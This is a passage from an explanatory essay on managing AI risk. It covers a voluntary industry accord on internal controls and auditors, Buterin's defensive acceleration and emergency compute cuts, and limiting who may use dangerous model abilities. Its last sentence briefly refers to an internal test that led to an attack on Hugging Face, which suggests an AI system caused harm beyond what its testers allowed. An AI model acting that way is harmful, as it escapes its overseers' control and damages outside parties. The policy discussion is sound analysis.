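On 25 September the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents. Four days later, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors ("Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development", Associated Press, 2026). The voluntary accord could make accidents less likely, but no court can enforce it, and it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

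### Which technologies come first, and who gets them

People can also change the order in which technologies arrive. In "My techno-optimism" (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, such as software that is very hard to break into and systems that remove germs from indoor air. He calls this defensive acceleration. If these technologies arrive before AI that can design viruses, that AI will do less damage.

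This avoids much of the conflict between benefits and safety, because clean air and secure software are worth having even if the doom warnings are wrong. It also doesn't require rivals to trust each other. But many discoveries help attackers as well as defenders, as Anthropic's work on encryption did, and air filters wouldn't stop a superintelligent system that had found another way to harm people. Buterin seems to accept that defence may not be enough, since in 2025 he also suggested building the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency.

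Developers can favour benefits over dangers more directly by deciding who may use which abilities. For example, they can give a hospital an AI system that designs cancer drugs without giving the public a version that also designs viruses. Such limits harm patients much less than a general delay would, as long as the dangerous and useful abilities can be separated.

However, if only a few companies and governments can use the strongest models, they gain power over everyone else, and outsiders can't check their claims. Restricting customers' access also doesn't address dangers inside the company, such as the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.
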